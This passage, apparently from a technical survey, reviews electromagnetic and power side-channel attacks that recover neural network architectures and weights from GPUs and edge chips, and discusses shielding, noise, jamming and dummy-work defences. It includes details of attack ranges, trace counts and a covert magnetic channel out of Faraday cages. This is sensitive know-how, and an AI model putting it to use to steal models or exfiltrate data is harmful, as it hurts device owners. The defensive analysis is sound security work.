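Moving the probe can also reduce accuracy, though perhaps only slightly if the board stays the same. When Liu and colleagues dismantled their equipment and set it up again with the same board, ScaAR's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 84.4% to 80.0%. In *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026) trained a network on traces of an encryption chip in Munich or Zurich, then tested it on traces of another chip in the other city's laboratory. They positioned the second probe by eye from a photograph.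 The leak was still detectable, but performance dropped significantly.

Attackers can prepare for such differences. Bursztein and colleagues got better results on the second chip by training with many probe positions than with the single best one, even when the single position supplied about five times as much data. Bhasin and colleagues largely removed the loss in their experiments by training on several devices. An attacker could do the same with a few Raspberry Pis, which are cheap and easy to buy. But this may not work everywhere. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a study of eavesdropping through phone sensors, warns that traces from a few phones do not cover all the ways an unfamiliar phone can differ.

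The attack also depends on which chip runs the model. Raspberry Pi's add-on board runs language models on a separate accelerator instead of the main processor, and many other edge devices use a GPU. Alhalawani and colleagues expect GPUs to be harder targets. Someone attacking an accelerator would have to find the leak on that chip and collect new training traces, as Pankner and colleagues did for images on the Edge TPU.

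## Recording a GPU from metres away

The attacks on the Edge TPU, the Jetson boards and the Raspberry Pi's language model all used a probe at or very near the chip. GPUs also give off signals that travel much farther. Researchers read a network's layers from a few millimetres away in 2021, from two metres in 2022 and from about six metres in 2026. These attacks recovered the networks' architectures but not their weights. One team has looked for weights from a metre away and found only faint signs of them.

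### From the power cable to the next room

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The current in the cable rises while the GPU works and drops sharply at the end of each operation, because the GPU waits for all its cores to finish before it starts the next one. The sensor took only 47,000 readings a second, far too few to follow individual multiplications, and the values being processed made no visible difference to the signal. The attacker could still see what kind of operation was running and for how long.

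The researchers trained a neural network to label each reading with an operation, and others to estimate each layer's settings. The separate estimates could contradict each other, so they looked for the set of whole numbers x₁, x₂, … that made

(x₁ − e₁)² + (x₂ − e₂)² + …

as small as possible, where e₁, e₂, … are the original estimates and each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input. Suppose the estimates are that one layer produces 126 values at each position and that the next layer receives 130. These have to be the same number, and 128 changes the estimates least.

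On one card, the method labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. However, labelling every reading "convolution" would have been right 75% of the time, because convolutional layers run for so long. Counting the corrections that the recovered list of operations needs, as in the Edge TPU attack, is more informative. The list needed no corrections for 40 of the 64 test networks, and the average was about 12 per 100 operations.

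The attack also worked on a second copy of the same card in a different computer, where it labelled 94.5% of readings correctly. But the attacker has to reach a cable that is normally inside the computer's case, and Maia and colleagues assume the attacker knows the size and number of the inputs.

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues moved the receiver two metres away, and then behind a 16 cm drywall partition. They used a signal related to the graphics card's memory clock. On an RTX 2080, whose memory transfers data at 13,600 MHz, the signal appears at an eighth of that frequency, 1,700 MHz. Its strength varies with how heavily the GPU is using its memory.

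Card makers vary the clock frequency slightly to meet limits on radio interference. This spreads the signal's energy over a wider band and makes it harder to separate from noise. But the variation follows a repeating pattern, which an attacker can learn from their own card and reverse in the victim's recording. Reversing it in the recording from behind the wall revealed layer features that noise had hidden.

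Liang and colleagues then identified the layers largely by eye and estimated their settings from how long each one took. For one input size, a convolutional layer lasted about 14,200 samples with 32 filters, 27,500 with 64 and 52,800 with 128. Other settings were harder to separate. With a smaller input, two quite different layers lasted 23,257 and 23,815 samples on average, but the length varied by 600 to 800 samples from run to run, so an attacker would need several recordings to choose between them. The researchers could not reliably distinguish very short layers and described the work as preliminary.

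### The GPU as an accidental radio transmitter

ModelSpy, a 2026 attack by Xiao and colleagues, works much like AM radio. A radio station transmits a wave at a fixed frequency, called the carrier, and varies its strength to follow the sound. The receiver discards the carrier and keeps the changes in strength.

A GPU emits carriers whenever it is on, from its memory clocks, voltage regulators and other circuits. When the GPU runs a network, it constantly reads from and writes to memory, and this activity changes the strength of the carriers:

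received signal = carrier × memory activity

Suppose one layer keeps memory activity at 6 units for ten milliseconds and the next keeps it at 9 units for two milliseconds. The carrier oscillates billions of times a second, but its height stays at 6 for the first ten milliseconds and at 9 for the next two. An attacker who records only the height can tell when each layer ends, how long it takes and how heavily it uses memory.

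The memory clocks of all five cards in the study ran above 6 GHz, beyond the range of the researchers' receiver. But the emissions cover such a wide band that the researchers could detect the same inference anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. They tuned to 5 GHz because Wi-Fi in that band usually starts at 5.15 GHz.

The receiver took 8 million samples a second. The researchers removed sudden spikes, rescaled the signal so that distance mattered less, and averaged each block of 800 samples, which left 10,000 values a second. The average recording lasted 0.12 seconds, so it was reduced to about 1,200 values. In the Raspberry Pi attack, a recording of a single word contained 11.25 million samples. Recovering an architecture takes much less data because each layer produces a sustained pattern, whereas a word changes only the details of one operation.

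### Training mostly on memory logs

As with the Edge TPU, there are far too many possible architectures for an attacker to compare the recording with a signature of each. The GPU's software also chooses among several ways of computing a convolution, so identical layers can leave different patterns.

ModelSpy uses a neural network to label each moment of the recording with a type of layer. The network draws on the whole recording to choose each label, which helps where the signal is noisy. For example, an unclear signal straight after a convolution is more likely to come from a normalisation layer, which rescales the convolution's output, than from another convolution. The network also estimates the layer's settings at every moment and keeps the most common estimate, so a few bad readings do little harm.

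To train the network, Xiao and colleagues needed recordings labelled with the correct layer at every moment. Radio recordings are laborious to label because the receiver and the GPU do not share a clock, so the researchers used a profiling program, which logs memory activity and the current layer together. They logged 2,300 architectures on each card and added artificial noise to make the logs look more like emissions. They trained the network on these logs, then briefly on real emissions from another 260 architectures.

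Training on emissions alone gave an average accuracy of 92.5% for layer types and 86.2% for settings. Starting with the memory logs raised these figures to 97.6% and about 94%, eliminating about two-thirds of the errors in layer types. The extra preparation mainly involved leaving a program running.

### How well ModelSpy recovers an architecture

The main test used 260 architectures that the network had not seen, on five desktop cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series. The researchers then tested the effects of walls and distance, using 100 unseen architectures on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti.

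| Condition | Moments given the right layer type | Settings recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All five cards | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, no wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, five metres | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained on another card of the same generation | 85% to 92% | 80% to 84% |
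| Trained on a card of another generation | 70.5% | 68% |

At seven metres, the accuracy for layer types fell to 42.3%. The antenna was one metre from the computer except in tests of distance. AlphaGalileo's press release, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, gives the 97.6% figure close to the six-metre figure, so a reader could easily think the 97.6% was measured from six metres away.

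The percentages for layer types also overstate the results, for the same reason as in the power-cable study. The recovered lists of layers needed an average of 14 corrections per 100 entries. The figure was fewer than 5 for AlexNet, an older image classifier with few layers, and about 20 for ResNet-101, which has many.

Xiao and colleagues also tried the power-cable method on their radio recordings, after removing noise. It labelled 87.1% of moments correctly, but its lists needed 49 corrections per 100 entries. ModelSpy had almost the same accuracy at five metres, 86.7%. Its errors may fall in different places, but a list recovered from five metres could contain many more mistakes than one from one metre.

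To test the recovered designs, the researchers rebuilt four image classifiers from the recordings and trained them on the same data as the originals. The copies' accuracy was within one percentage point of the originals'. This shows that the recovered designs work, but not that they are exact. In the same kind of test, Maia and colleagues' copies of AlexNet were about 85% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the original.

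Walls had little effect on the attack, but distance had a large one. In open space, a signal received at seven metres has about half the power it has at five metres, since (5/7)² is 0.51. Losing half the power reduced the accuracy from 86.7% to 42.3%, so the attack fails quite suddenly near the edge of its range. An attacker could extend that range with an antenna that collects more of the signal, and in principle collecting four times the power would double it.

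The choice of software mattered almost as much as the choice of card. When ModelSpy was trained on networks running in PyTorch, a common AI library, it labelled only 66.9% of moments correctly on networks running in TensorFlow, another common library. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%. An attacker who does not know which card or software the victim uses can prepare for several combinations at home.

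ModelSpy is the clearest case so far of an attack that needs only one measurement. The attacker does not touch the computer, supply inputs or know how many inputs it is processing, and the recording takes a fraction of a second. An attacker who stayed longer could probably get more accurate results, because the architecture is the same on every run. Near a busy computer, they could record about 500 inferences in a minute and keep the most common label for each layer. This would correct random errors, but not layers that the attacker's network consistently mislabels.

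### What the architecture is worth

An attacker would mainly use a recovered architecture to train a stand-in network, then design images on it that also fool the victim's network. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. They shifted every pixel up or down by the same small amount, choosing the direction that increased the stand-in's error. The table shows how often the altered images fooled each victim network.

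| Victim | Average of five common stand-ins | Best stand-in with a different architecture | Stand-in built by ModelSpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17% | 17% | 44% |
| VGG | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| ResNet-34 | 42% | 60% | 64% |
| ResNet-101 | 41% | 56% | 56% |
| Vision Transformer | 24% | 20% | 59% |

The average success rate rose from 31% to 54%. In a similar test with 100 categories, it rose from 39% to 59%. The researchers describe the lower figures as results for an ensemble of stand-ins, but they match the average of the five individual stand-ins, one of which has the victim's architecture. The gain is therefore over an attacker who picks one of the five at random. An attacker who designed each image to fool all five at once might do better than one who picks at random, which would make the stolen architecture less useful.

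The benefit also varies a lot between victims. An attacker facing ResNet-101 would have done just as well using its smaller relative, ResNet-34, as a stand-in. Against the Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model, no stand-in with a different architecture succeeded more than 20% of the time, while ModelSpy's stand-in succeeded 59% of the time. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning the network's family, and an imperfect list of layers may be enough to identify it. A product's manual or a published description might also reveal the family, and then the antenna would add little.

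The attacker also needs suitable images to train the stand-in, because the antenna does not provide them. Such images are easy to find for road signs but may be hard to find for a specialised medical scanner.

### Looking for weights through glass

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from a Jetson with a near-field probe and also looked for weights in far-field recordings. For the far-field recordings, they ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, and placed an antenna 25 cm from the chip, then 100 cm away with glass in between.

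The researchers tuned the receiver to 2,565 MHz, the clock frequency of the GPU's processing cores. The memory signal is much stronger, but it mainly reveals which operation is running. They expected the values being multiplied to affect the core clock's signal more, because that clock is closer to the circuits that handle those values.

A leakage test on 300,000 traces could detect a difference between recordings in which one weight was fixed and recordings in which it was random, which shows that the weight affects the emissions. In one version of the test, with the antenna 25 cm away, the GPU processed 128 copies of the same input together. In real use, the inputs would usually differ.

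The researchers then tried to recover individual weights from 100 cm away. They recorded each of 4,000 inputs 500 times, for a total of 2 million traces. Averaging 500 recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √500, or about 22. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights combined in each stored result, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth.

The attack targeted one weight in each of three weight grids in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first among the candidates in one grid, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The attack therefore identified one weight and narrowed each of the others down to about a dozen possibilities. One million traces from 25 cm away, without the glass, gave better results than the 2 million from 100 cm.

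Collecting 2 million traces at 30 recordings a second would take about 18.5 hours. Throughout that time, the attacker would have to know every input and have each one repeated 500 times, which someone in a corridor cannot arrange. An attacker who did not know the other seven weights would also have to search far more possibilities, as in the near-field attack on adapters. Horvath and colleagues present the experiment as proof that weights leak into the far field, but write that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical".

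As on the Raspberry Pi, the recordings also showed how many tokens the model had generated, so an eavesdropper might learn the length of a reply without recovering any of its words.

### From desktop cards to edge devices

Nobody has shown that ModelSpy works on a typical edge device. It was tested on five desktop cards, which can each draw more than 100 watts, while the Edge TPU draws about 2 watts. A smaller chip usually gives off a weaker signal, so the range could be much shorter than six metres. On a Jetson board, the GPU also shares its memory with the main processor, so other programs using that memory would also change the signal.

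Xiao and colleagues also had the GPU process batches of 64 to 784 images at once, as a company might on a server, whereas a camera that has to react quickly usually processes one frame at a time. If a batch of 64 takes 0.12 seconds and the time shrinks in proportion, one image takes about 2 milliseconds. At ModelSpy's reduced sampling rate, an attacker would get 19 values in that time, far too few to label the hundreds of operations in a network like ResNet-101. In practice a single image takes longer than its share of a batch, because it does not keep the whole GPU busy. An attacker could also keep more of the receiver's 8 million samples a second, but averaging fewer samples into each value would leave more noise.

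The earlier studies disagree about how well small batches protect a network. Maia and colleagues needed batches of about 64 to 96 for ordinary image classifiers and suggest processing single images as a defence, though they expect a faster and more sensitive sensor to work with smaller batches. Liang and colleagues needed only one image at a time on their card if the image was at least 96 by 96 pixels, but could not distinguish the layers with 28 by 28 pixel images in batches of three. Most cameras produce images well above 96 pixels across, so processing them singly may not protect the network. Edge chips are also slower than desktop cards, so each layer takes longer to run, which could help an attacker.

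Edge devices often run networks with specialised software that merges operations, such as a convolution and the ReLU that follows it. Xiao and colleagues report that ModelSpy lost little accuracy on merged operations once they added labels for them, apart from some errors with normalisation layers. It would still need training on the edge device's own software, because it did badly when they switched libraries without retraining it. Layers with unusual settings that are missing from the training data are also hard to recover.

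The surroundings could also shorten the range. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer made ModelSpy less accurate, and a metal enclosure can block much of the signal. A larger antenna could extend the range. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used a parabolic dish to run the attack from more than ten metres away, but they give no accuracy figures. A dish is much harder to hide than the backpack antenna, although an attacker targeting a roadside device might be able to set one up in a parked van or a nearby building.

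## Shielding and the ways around it

An attacker with an antenna depends on the radio waves that escape from a device. The maker can weaken those waves by enclosing the chip or the whole device in metal, without changing the network, the software or the chip. Hubing (2024) points out in *Shielding*, a set of course notes for engineers, that nearly all high-speed electronics already have some shielding, such as a metal case or a cover over particular components. This shielding is usually meant to prevent radio interference, so a product can have enough for that purpose and still emit a signal that an eavesdropper can use.

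### How metal weakens a field

A changing field drives currents in a sheet of metal, and these currents produce a field that opposes the original. The metal reflects much of the wave. The rest fades exponentially with depth as the metal absorbs it and turns it into heat. The skin depth is the distance over which the wave falls to about 37% of its strength. In copper, it is about 8.5 mm at 60 Hz but less than a thousandth of a millimetre at 5 GHz, the frequency to which the ModelSpy attackers tuned their receiver.

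Engineers measure the result in decibels (dB):

shielding effectiveness = 20 × log₁₀(field without the shield / field with the shield)

A 20 dB shield leaves a tenth of the field strength, and a 40 dB shield leaves a hundredth. Power varies with the square of field strength, so 40 dB leaves one ten-thousandth of the power.

Solid metal can shield much better than this. In an exercise from the University of Oviedo's *Electromagnetic Compatibility Testing*, a copper sheet 0.05 mm thick provides 177 dB of shielding at 200 MHz, 92 dB from absorption and 85 dB from reflection. That would make the field about 700 million times weaker. Real enclosures fall far short of this because the field leaks out by other routes.

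### Openings, cables and slow magnetic fields

Currents have to flow freely over the surface of an enclosure to cancel the field, and a slot forces them to take a detour. A common estimate for an enclosure with one slot of length l is

shielding effectiveness = 20 × log₁₀(λ / 2l)

where λ is the wavelength. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a 3 mm slot limits the enclosure to 20 dB. A 3 cm slot provides no protection and can act as an antenna. Seams often leak more than holes because they are longer. Two panels joined by screws 3 cm apart may look tightly closed but make good contact only at the screws, so Hubing recommends conductive gaskets or springy metal fingers along the joint.

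A shield usually needs holes for cooling. Many small holes leak less than a few large ones with the same total area, and deep holes leak less than shallow ones because a narrow metal tunnel blocks waves much longer than its width. By Hubing's approximation, a hole 5 mm wide and 1 cm deep weakens a 5 GHz signal by about 59 dB, but running a wire through the hole removes this benefit.

A single unshielded, unfiltered cable can also cancel the whole benefit of a metal enclosure, because the wire and the enclosure together act as an antenna. The product may even radiate more than it would with no enclosure. A filter where the power cable leaves the enclosure can block radio frequencies, but it has to let the supply current through, including slow changes in that current. Someone who can reach the cable outside the shield may therefore still be able to tell how hard the chip is working. For data,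 CISA's *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019), US government advice on protecting equipment from electromagnetic pulses, recommends fibre-optic cables that contain no metal.

Edge devices need several of these openings. A camera needs a hole for its lens, and by the estimate above, a 15 mm hole would let out about half of a 5 GHz field. A device with Wi-Fi has to let its own radio waves out. The maker can instead put a metal cover over only the processor, leaving the lens and antenna outside, but the circuit board's wiring still has to pass under the cover.

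Thin metal also does little against slowly changing magnetic fields, because the currents that would cancel them die away too soon. According to Hubing, thin conductive sheets are generally poor magnetic shields below a few hundred kilohertz. At a few kilohertz or less, designers need a magnetic material such as mu-metal, a nickel-iron alloy that draws in the field and guides it around the device. The material has to surround the device completely, and it stops working if the field is strong enough to saturate it.

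This weakness matters because Maia and colleagues identified a network's layers from the magnetic field of a GPU's power cable, using only frequencies below about 23.5 kHz.

### The case for shielding

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues argue that metal shielding alone would solve the problem of far-field leakage. The device would then not need shuffling, which randomises the order of operations, or masking, which splits secret values into random parts. They did not test a shield, but rough calculations support their view.

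In open space, a wave's field strength halves when the distance doubles, so a 20 dB shield has the same effect as moving the antenna ten times as far away. ModelSpy's range of six metres would shrink to about 60 cm with a 20 dB shield and about 6 cm with a 40 dB shield. At 6 cm, the attacker in the corridor would have to hold the antenna almost against the computer. An ordinary computer case does not shield enough, because Xiao and colleagues made their recordings from outside the side panel.

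Shielding would make reading weights from a distance even harder. Horvath and colleagues used 2 million traces to look for individual weights from a metre away. If a 20 dB shield reduced the correlation to a tenth, an attacker would need 100 times as many traces. Collecting those 200 million traces at 30 a second would take 77 days, and with a 40 dB shield it would take 21 years.

These estimates assume that most of the noise comes from outside the shield, for example from Wi-Fi or the receiver itself. A shield weakens signals from the chip's unrelated activity as much as the signal that leaks the secret, so it does not make the two harder to separate. If noise from inside the device dominates, as it may for a probe held close to the chip, a shield can greatly weaken the signal while removing very little of its information.

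Horvath and colleagues are less optimistic about shielding against near-field attacks, because the attacker has free access to the device. Someone willing to remove a heat sink and cool the chip with an external fan, as in the attacks on the Jetson boards, can also take off a metal lid. The lid would delay them only by minutes, unless opening it made the device erase its secrets.

### Sending a radio signal through the shield

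Engineers usually test a shield by measuring what the device gives off. In *ShieldBypass*, Awal and Rahman (2026) tested an attacker who also sends in a radio signal and measures the reflection.

The reflection depends on the chip's impedance, which is how strongly its circuits oppose an alternating current. Impedance changes slightly as transistors switch, so it varies with what the chip is doing. If the chip has impedance Z and the probe has impedance P, the share of the wave that comes back is

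Γ = (Z − P) / (Z + P)

Suppose the probe's impedance is 50 ohms and the chip's is 100 ohms when idle. A third of the wave then comes back. If the chip's impedance rises to 110 ohms during a calculation, the share rises to 37.5%. Real changes are smaller, but the attacker can transmit more power to make them easier to measure. They can also practise on a copy of the device to find the frequencies at which the shield works badly and the reflection reveals the most.

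Awal and Rahman tested a microcontroller and a simple processor built on a reconfigurable chip. They report the same general behaviour on both but give detailed results only for the reconfigurable chip. They covered it with copper and then with two layered materials, and aimed signals between 5 and 6 GHz at it. The processor ran three programs, which left it idle, blinked a light or did heavy arithmetic. They collected 500 traces for each program, then trained a classifier to recognise the program from either the chip's own emissions or the reflected signal.

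| Shield | Shielding effectiveness above 3 GHz | Accuracy from the chip's emissions | Accuracy from the reflected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Below 33 dB | 59.1% | 71.7% |
| Aluminium with a cobalt-tantalum-zirconium alloy | Below 24 dB | 62.9% | 89.0% |
| Copper with a cobalt-nickel-iron alloy | Below 20 dB | 69.8% | 84.9% |

With three programs, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The chip's emissions therefore still revealed some information through every shield, and more through the weaker ones. Awal and Rahman also write that the reflected signal gave an accuracy of about 99%, but their detailed results contradict this.

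The comparison between the two methods may not be fair. Awal and Rahman also report each classifier's specificity, the share of traces from other categories that it kept out of a given category. With three equally common categories, an accuracy of 71.7% implies an average specificity of about 86%, but they report 96.9%, which is what ten categories would give. The other two results for the reflected signal also fit ten categories almost exactly, while all the results for the chip's emissions fit three. If the classifier did sort the reflected signals into ten categories, guessing would have been right only 10% of the time. The attack would then be stronger than it looks, but the last two columns of the table would describe different tasks.

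In either case, the attacker learned only what kind of work the processor was doing. The experiment did not involve a neural network, and Awal and Rahman recovered no weights.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Each trace was an average of 100 measurements, the chip sent a signal to synchronise them, and the probe was just outside the shield. The material covered the chip but did not form a sealed box. A solid copper sheet should block far more than 33 dB, so either the copper was extremely thin or much of the signal went around its edges. Only the copper shield could have met CISA's guidelines, which call for at least 30 dB up to 10 GHz. A thicker, better-sealed enclosure might have given a different result.

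The obvious next experiment is to run a neural network behind the shield and look for its layers in the reflected signal. The receiver's bandwidth was 10 MHz, slightly wider than ModelSpy's, so it should be fast enough to follow layers that last for milliseconds. But the reflection may be too noisy if the attacker can't average 100 measurements.

### Creating a leak that was not there

An injected signal can also make a device emit information that would otherwise stay inside it. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, demonstrated this with an attack called InjectEave, which exploits components such as amplifiers and power converters. These components are nonlinear, meaning that their output is not simply proportional to their input. It also contains a little of the input's square. If a secret signal s and an injected carrier c reach the component together, the square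 is

(s + c)² = s² + c² + 2sc

The last term is a copy of the carrier whose strength varies with the secret. Speech in a headphone cable changes too slowly to radiate well, but a carrier at 900 MHz radiates easily and carries the speech with it. Yan and colleagues found no trace of the secrets when they searched for emissions up to 2 GHz without injecting a signal, or when they replaced the nonlinear component with a resistor.

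They tested the attack on 11 household devices, including headphones, a desk phone, fans and lamps. At their normal transmitting power, the range was one to six metres. With a $415 amplifier, they recovered audible speech from two models of headphones at up to 30 metres. An attacker can find a suitable frequency in advance by testing another pair of the same model, because the best frequency for one pair of headphones also worked on two others of that model.

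None of these devices ran an AI model. The lamp results are the most relevant to edge AI, because the attack revealed how much power a lamp was drawing. If it worked the same way on a smart camera's power supply, someone across the room might be able to follow how hard the processor was working. In a separate test on an amplifier, Yan and colleagues recovered signals of up to 16 kHz, which covers most of the range in which Maia and colleagues found the layers of a network. However, the attack on lamps only had to recover a steady brightness level, while following a network would mean tracking rapid changes in power through a supply designed to smooth them out.

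Yan and colleagues write that shielding weakens the attack but cannot guarantee security, because a well-resourced attacker can transmit more power. They tested barriers of glass, wood and concrete, but not metal.

The carrier passes through the shield on the way in and again on the way out, so a 20 dB shield weakens the returning signal by 40 dB. To compensate, the attacker would have to raise the transmitter's power from the usual 63 milliwatts to about 630 watts. With a 40 dB shield, the attacker would need more than 6 megawatts. In practice, the attacker would do better to move closer or find a frequency at which the shield leaks.

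Transmitting also exposes the attacker to detection, whereas an antenna that only receives gives off almost nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that devices could monitor for unexpected carrier signals. Cheaper wiring changes can also help. Twisting the two wires of a speaker cable together reduced the leaked signal by 10.7 dB relative to the noise.

### Magnetic signals from inside a Faraday cage

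A Faraday cage is a conductive enclosure that blocks electric fields and radio waves. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) sent data out of one using the magnetic field of a GPU's power cable. Their system, MagWhisper, is a covert channel, meaning that a program on the victim's machine deliberately sends the data. The attacker must first get that program onto the GPU. The method is designed for computers with no network connection.

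The program alternates between calculating and accessing memory, which makes the current in the cable, and therefore its magnetic field, rise and fall. If each calculation takes 2 milliseconds and each memory access 3, the field repeats this cycle 200 times a second. Halving both times doubles the frequency, and the receiver reads the different frequencies as different bits. The cable carries about 30 amperes and produces a field of about 100 microteslas. The sensor can detect fields of about one nanotesla, 100,000 times weaker, so the signal can lose most of its strength and still be readable.

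MagWhisper sent 133 bits a second over up to 35 cm, with an error rate below 1.2%. It worked through walls, and also with the computer inside a Faraday cage and the receiver in a drawer. The idea is older than AI accelerators. *ODINI* (2018) used the magnetic field of an ordinary processor to get data out of a Faraday cage, and *MAGNETO* (2018) reports a speed of 40 bits a second and a range of 100 to 150 cm.

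At 133 bits a second, a ten-character password takes less than a second to send and a prompt of 1,000 characters takes about a minute. A language-model adapter with a million 16-bit weights would take about 33 hours, and a model with a billion 8-bit weights would take nearly two years. The channel is therefore a much greater threat to passwords and conversations than to large models.

Xiao and colleagues also picked up the same program's signals at gigahertz frequencies. These signals reached 14 metres with an error rate below 0.7%, but the researchers note that shielding can block them. A Faraday cage would leave this attacker with only the magnetic signal, which has a much shorter range.

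MagWhisper's sender chooses strong, regular patterns that a receiver can recognise easily, while an ordinary network produces whatever pattern its layers create, so the paper does not show that someone could identify a network's layers through a cage. But the magnetic field comes from the same kind of cable that Maia and colleagues measured from a few millimetres away, and a cage designed to stop radio waves may do little to weaken it. An attacker outside the cage would need a far more sensitive sensor than theirs to find the layers.

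### Which attackers a shield stops

A well-sealed shield should stop a passer-by who only listens with an antenna, including the attacker with a backpack in the corridor, who would otherwise need just a fraction of a second. For a roadside unit or a hospital instrument in a locked cabinet, which strangers can approach but not touch, a shield may be the most useful protection the maker can add.

A shield is less reliable against an attacker who transmits, but it still forces them to come closer, use more power or search for a frequency that it blocks poorly, all of which increase the risk of being caught. No one has yet recovered a network by transmitting, even without a shield.

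A shield only delays an attacker who can open the device. The delay can still matter if the secret is a patient's scan or a user's prompt, because a visitor may not have the minutes needed to remove a soldered cover and place a probe before the device finishes its work. It makes no practical difference to someone who buys the same product to extract its weights, since they can remove the cover at home. A shield also leaves the power cable within reach, and anyone who can tap the cable can still measure a signal.

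A maker who relies on a shield should test the finished product with its cables attached, because Hubing warns that standard measurements of an empty enclosure do not show how well it will shield a particular circuit. The test should cover the frequencies at which the chip's clocks and memory radiate, and should include both signals the device emits and signals sent in from outside.

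## Noise injection, shuffling and masking

Besides shielding a device to weaken the signal that leaves it, makers can make the signal harder to interpret. Noise injection adds unrelated signals or activity, shuffling performs independent operations in a new random order on each run, and masking splits each sensitive value into random parts. Engineers first developed these methods for encryption chips. Horváth and colleagues report that every attack they reviewed assumes a device without countermeasures, so most published trace counts come from unprotected devices.

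### Why more traces overcome noise

In correlation analysis, the attacker has to tell the correct guess from the wrong ones. Suppose the correct guess has a true correlation of ρ with the signal and every wrong guess has a true correlation of zero. With n traces, each measured correlation is typically off by about 1/√n, so the gap between two of them is off by about √(2/n). For a particular wrong guess to come out ahead only once in 10,000 attempts, the gap has to be 3.72 times that error:

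ρ = 3.72 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 3.72² / ρ² ≈ 28/ρ²

A correlation of 0.10 therefore requires about 2,800 traces, and a correlation of 0.05 about 11,000. *Power Analysis Attacks* (Nagpal, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, gives the same rule without the constant, so that halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed.

According to *One for All, All for One*, early estimates of how often such attacks succeed relied on the assumption about wrong guesses, but later researchers argued that it does not always hold. It is a poor assumption for weights. In the microcontroller example, a guess of 5 for a weight of 3 had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise-free signal. If the closest wrong guess has a correlation of c with the correct one, the formula becomes 28/(ρ² × (1 − c)), so ruling out the 5 would take ten times as many traces. An attacker who only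 wants a working copy may not need to rule out very close guesses.

Noise works by lowering ρ. If the part of the signal that the attacker can predict has variance S and everything else has variance N, then

ρ = √(S / (S + N))

With S = 1 and N = 99, ρ is 0.10. To halve ρ to 0.05, the maker has to raise N to 399, about four times as much noise. The attacker then needs four times as many traces, which at 30 inferences a second means recording for six minutes instead of a minute and a half. The device has to produce the extra noise whenever it runs.

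An attacker who can repeat an input can average k recordings to divide the variance of random noise by k, so averaging four recordings cancels a fourfold increase in that variance. Averaging does not remove activity that is identical on every run, such as the chip's other multiplications for the same input, so the attacker must also vary the inputs. Kocher (2011) reports that power analysis has worked against hundreds of devices, including complex ones with noisy measurements and unpredictable parallel operations.

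### When the attacker has only one recording

Noise protects better against an attacker who cannot repeat the measurement. Suppose a secret has two possible values, which produce signals of 10 and 11 units, and the attacker picks whichever is closer to the measured signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 units, the attacker is wrong about 2% of the time. Raising the noise to 1 unit increases the error rate to about 31%. Averaging 16 recordings of the same secret would bring it back to about 2%, but a frame from a security camera or a word in a conversation may appear only once.

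A single recording can still contain many measurements of the same secret. ModelSpy, the radio attack on desktop graphics cards, averaged 800 samples into each value it used, which was possible because a layer lasts for many samples. In the Raspberry Pi attack, the model's last step multiplies each number in the hidden state by 128,256 different weights. If an attacker could use all those multiplications, they could reduce random noise by a factor of up to √128,256, or about 358. Noise therefore protects a secret much better when the chip handles it only briefly than when the chip uses it repeatedly.

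### Interference and jamming

Xiao and colleagues tested how well ModelSpy works under outside interference by placing a Wi-Fi access point near the victim's computer while another device downloaded data through it at about 240 megabits a second.

| Access point | Moments given the right layer type | Settings recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Two metres away | 96.6% | 85.5% |
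| One metre away | 88.4% | 80.7% |

The access point was a fairly easy test because most of its Wi-Fi signal fell outside the band the receiver recorded. It transmitted on a channel centred at 5.18 GHz, while the receiver recorded a band only 8 MHz wide around 5 GHz. A transmitter aimed at the attacker's frequency would probably disrupt the attack more, which is why Xiao and colleagues suggest deliberate jamming as a defence.

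A jammer would have to spread its power over 1,000 MHz, 125 times the width of the receiver's band, because the GPU's emissions cover the whole range from 5 to 6 GHz and the attacker can listen anywhere in it. Jamming would also disrupt legitimate signals in that range, which could include the 5 GHz Wi-Fi that a camera uses to send its own alerts.

An attacker who stays longer can also wait for gaps in the noise or average over many inferences. A probe held over the chip picks up a much stronger signal, which a jammer designed to defeat a distant antenna may not drown out.

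### Dummy work

Xiao and colleagues also suggest running dummy inferences on the GPU alongside the real one. They cite earlier research in which this reduced electromagnetic leakage, but warn that it can greatly slow each inference. They did not measure this slowdown for ModelSpy. Suppose a camera needs 20 milliseconds to analyse a frame and has 33 milliseconds before the next one arrives. If a dummy network of the same size shares the processor, both may take 40 milliseconds to finish, and the camera falls from 30 frames a second to 25.

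In *Countermeasures Against Power Analysis*, a second set of slides, Nagpal (2024) advises designers to make dummy operations the same kind as the real ones and to keep the total number constant. Otherwise, the attacker can recognise the dummies in the trace or learn from the running time how many there were.

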